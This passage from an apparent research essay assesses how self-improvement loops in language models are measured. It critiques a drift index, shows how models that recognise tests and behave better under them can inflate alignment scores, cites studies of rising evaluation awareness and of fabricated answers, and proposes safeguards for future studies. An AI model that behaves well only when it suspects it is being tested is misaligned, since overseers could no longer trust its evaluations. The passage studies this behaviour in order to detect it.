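The loop stops if the index goes above about 0.44. The experiments used Qwen3 8B, which rewrote its answers for up to 20 cycles with feedback in its prompt, while its weights stayed fixed. People labelled examples to help set the formula's four weightings, but they labelled whether an answer had drifted substantially, and a large drift can be an improvement.

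Like a KL penalty, the index measures how much a model changes, but not in which direction. Suppose a model first bluffs in one line, then later writes a careful paragraph admitting its doubts. If the four changes, in the order of the formula, are 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 0.3, the index is 0.495, and the loop stops because the model became more honest. If the model instead flatters the user from the start and keeps using almost the same words, the index stays near zero. *SAHOO* acknowledges that its method may miss faults present at the start.

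The paper's own results show that the index is a poor measure of conduct. On truthfulness questions, the index averaged 0.354, well below the limit, but separate checks of specific rules found 170 violations in the same tasks, including 91 fabrications. On programming tasks, the index averaged 0.320 and the checks found no violations. The checks come much closer to measuring alignment because they compare each answer with a norm.

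### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its alignment score can rise just because it has become better at recognising tests:

score = share recognised × good conduct when it recognises a test + share not recognised × good conduct otherwise

Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, its score rises from 80.4% to 83.9%, even though it behaves no differently in ordinary use.

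Those two recognition rates come from a real training run. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who had studied OpenAI's o3 reported that signs of test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model in reinforcement learning. The post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two open models that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of training with verifiable rewards. That model mentioned being tested about twice as often. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as training for capability continued. A loop that rewards only mathematics or code could therefore raise alignment scores by increasing test recognition.

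Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which mentioning a test had little effect on open reasoning models, and another in which it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced a bias in their answers. But an explicit notice is a stronger cue than a model's own suspicion, so the effect in ordinary tests may be smaller.

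Counting how often a model mentions a test also misses cases where it recognises the test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which training on documents about how tests work raised models' safety scores, although the models never mentioned being tested. More realistic scenarios can help, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some recognition may be unavoidable. Many serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that models don't yet do, so a scenario involving such work reveals that it is a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

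### A minimum set of measurements

A study that asks whether a loop improves capability and alignment together needs at least four things:

1. A hidden answer key. Researchers should keep it out of training and judging, as Zhou did. They should also sample each problem many times and record which problems the model gains and loses, because the average hides losses.
2. Harmful and harmless versions of the same task. For each version, they should record refusals, attempts and completed tasks separately, using several hundred different prompts. Some tasks should take many steps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of 210 safety benchmarks use only single exchanges, which can't show what an agent does once it has started work.
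3. Control models. An untrained copy, tested repeatedly, shows how much the scores vary by chance. A second copy, trained on answers from a fixed source, shows what ordinary fine-tuning does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly recommends comparing improvement methods from the same starting model with equal resources. For an agent that rewrites its memory or tools, the control is a twin that can't change.
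4. Scores after every round, from at least three training runs. When Xu and colleagues repeated one method with different random seeds, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The training signal is no substitute for these tests. In another of their runs, the majority vote that served as the reward became more accurate, rising from 78% to 85%, while the model collapsed into endless repetition. Researchers should also track signs of test recognition in each round. If these rise along with the alignment score, the improvement needs checking on tasks that the model can't easily tell from ordinary use.
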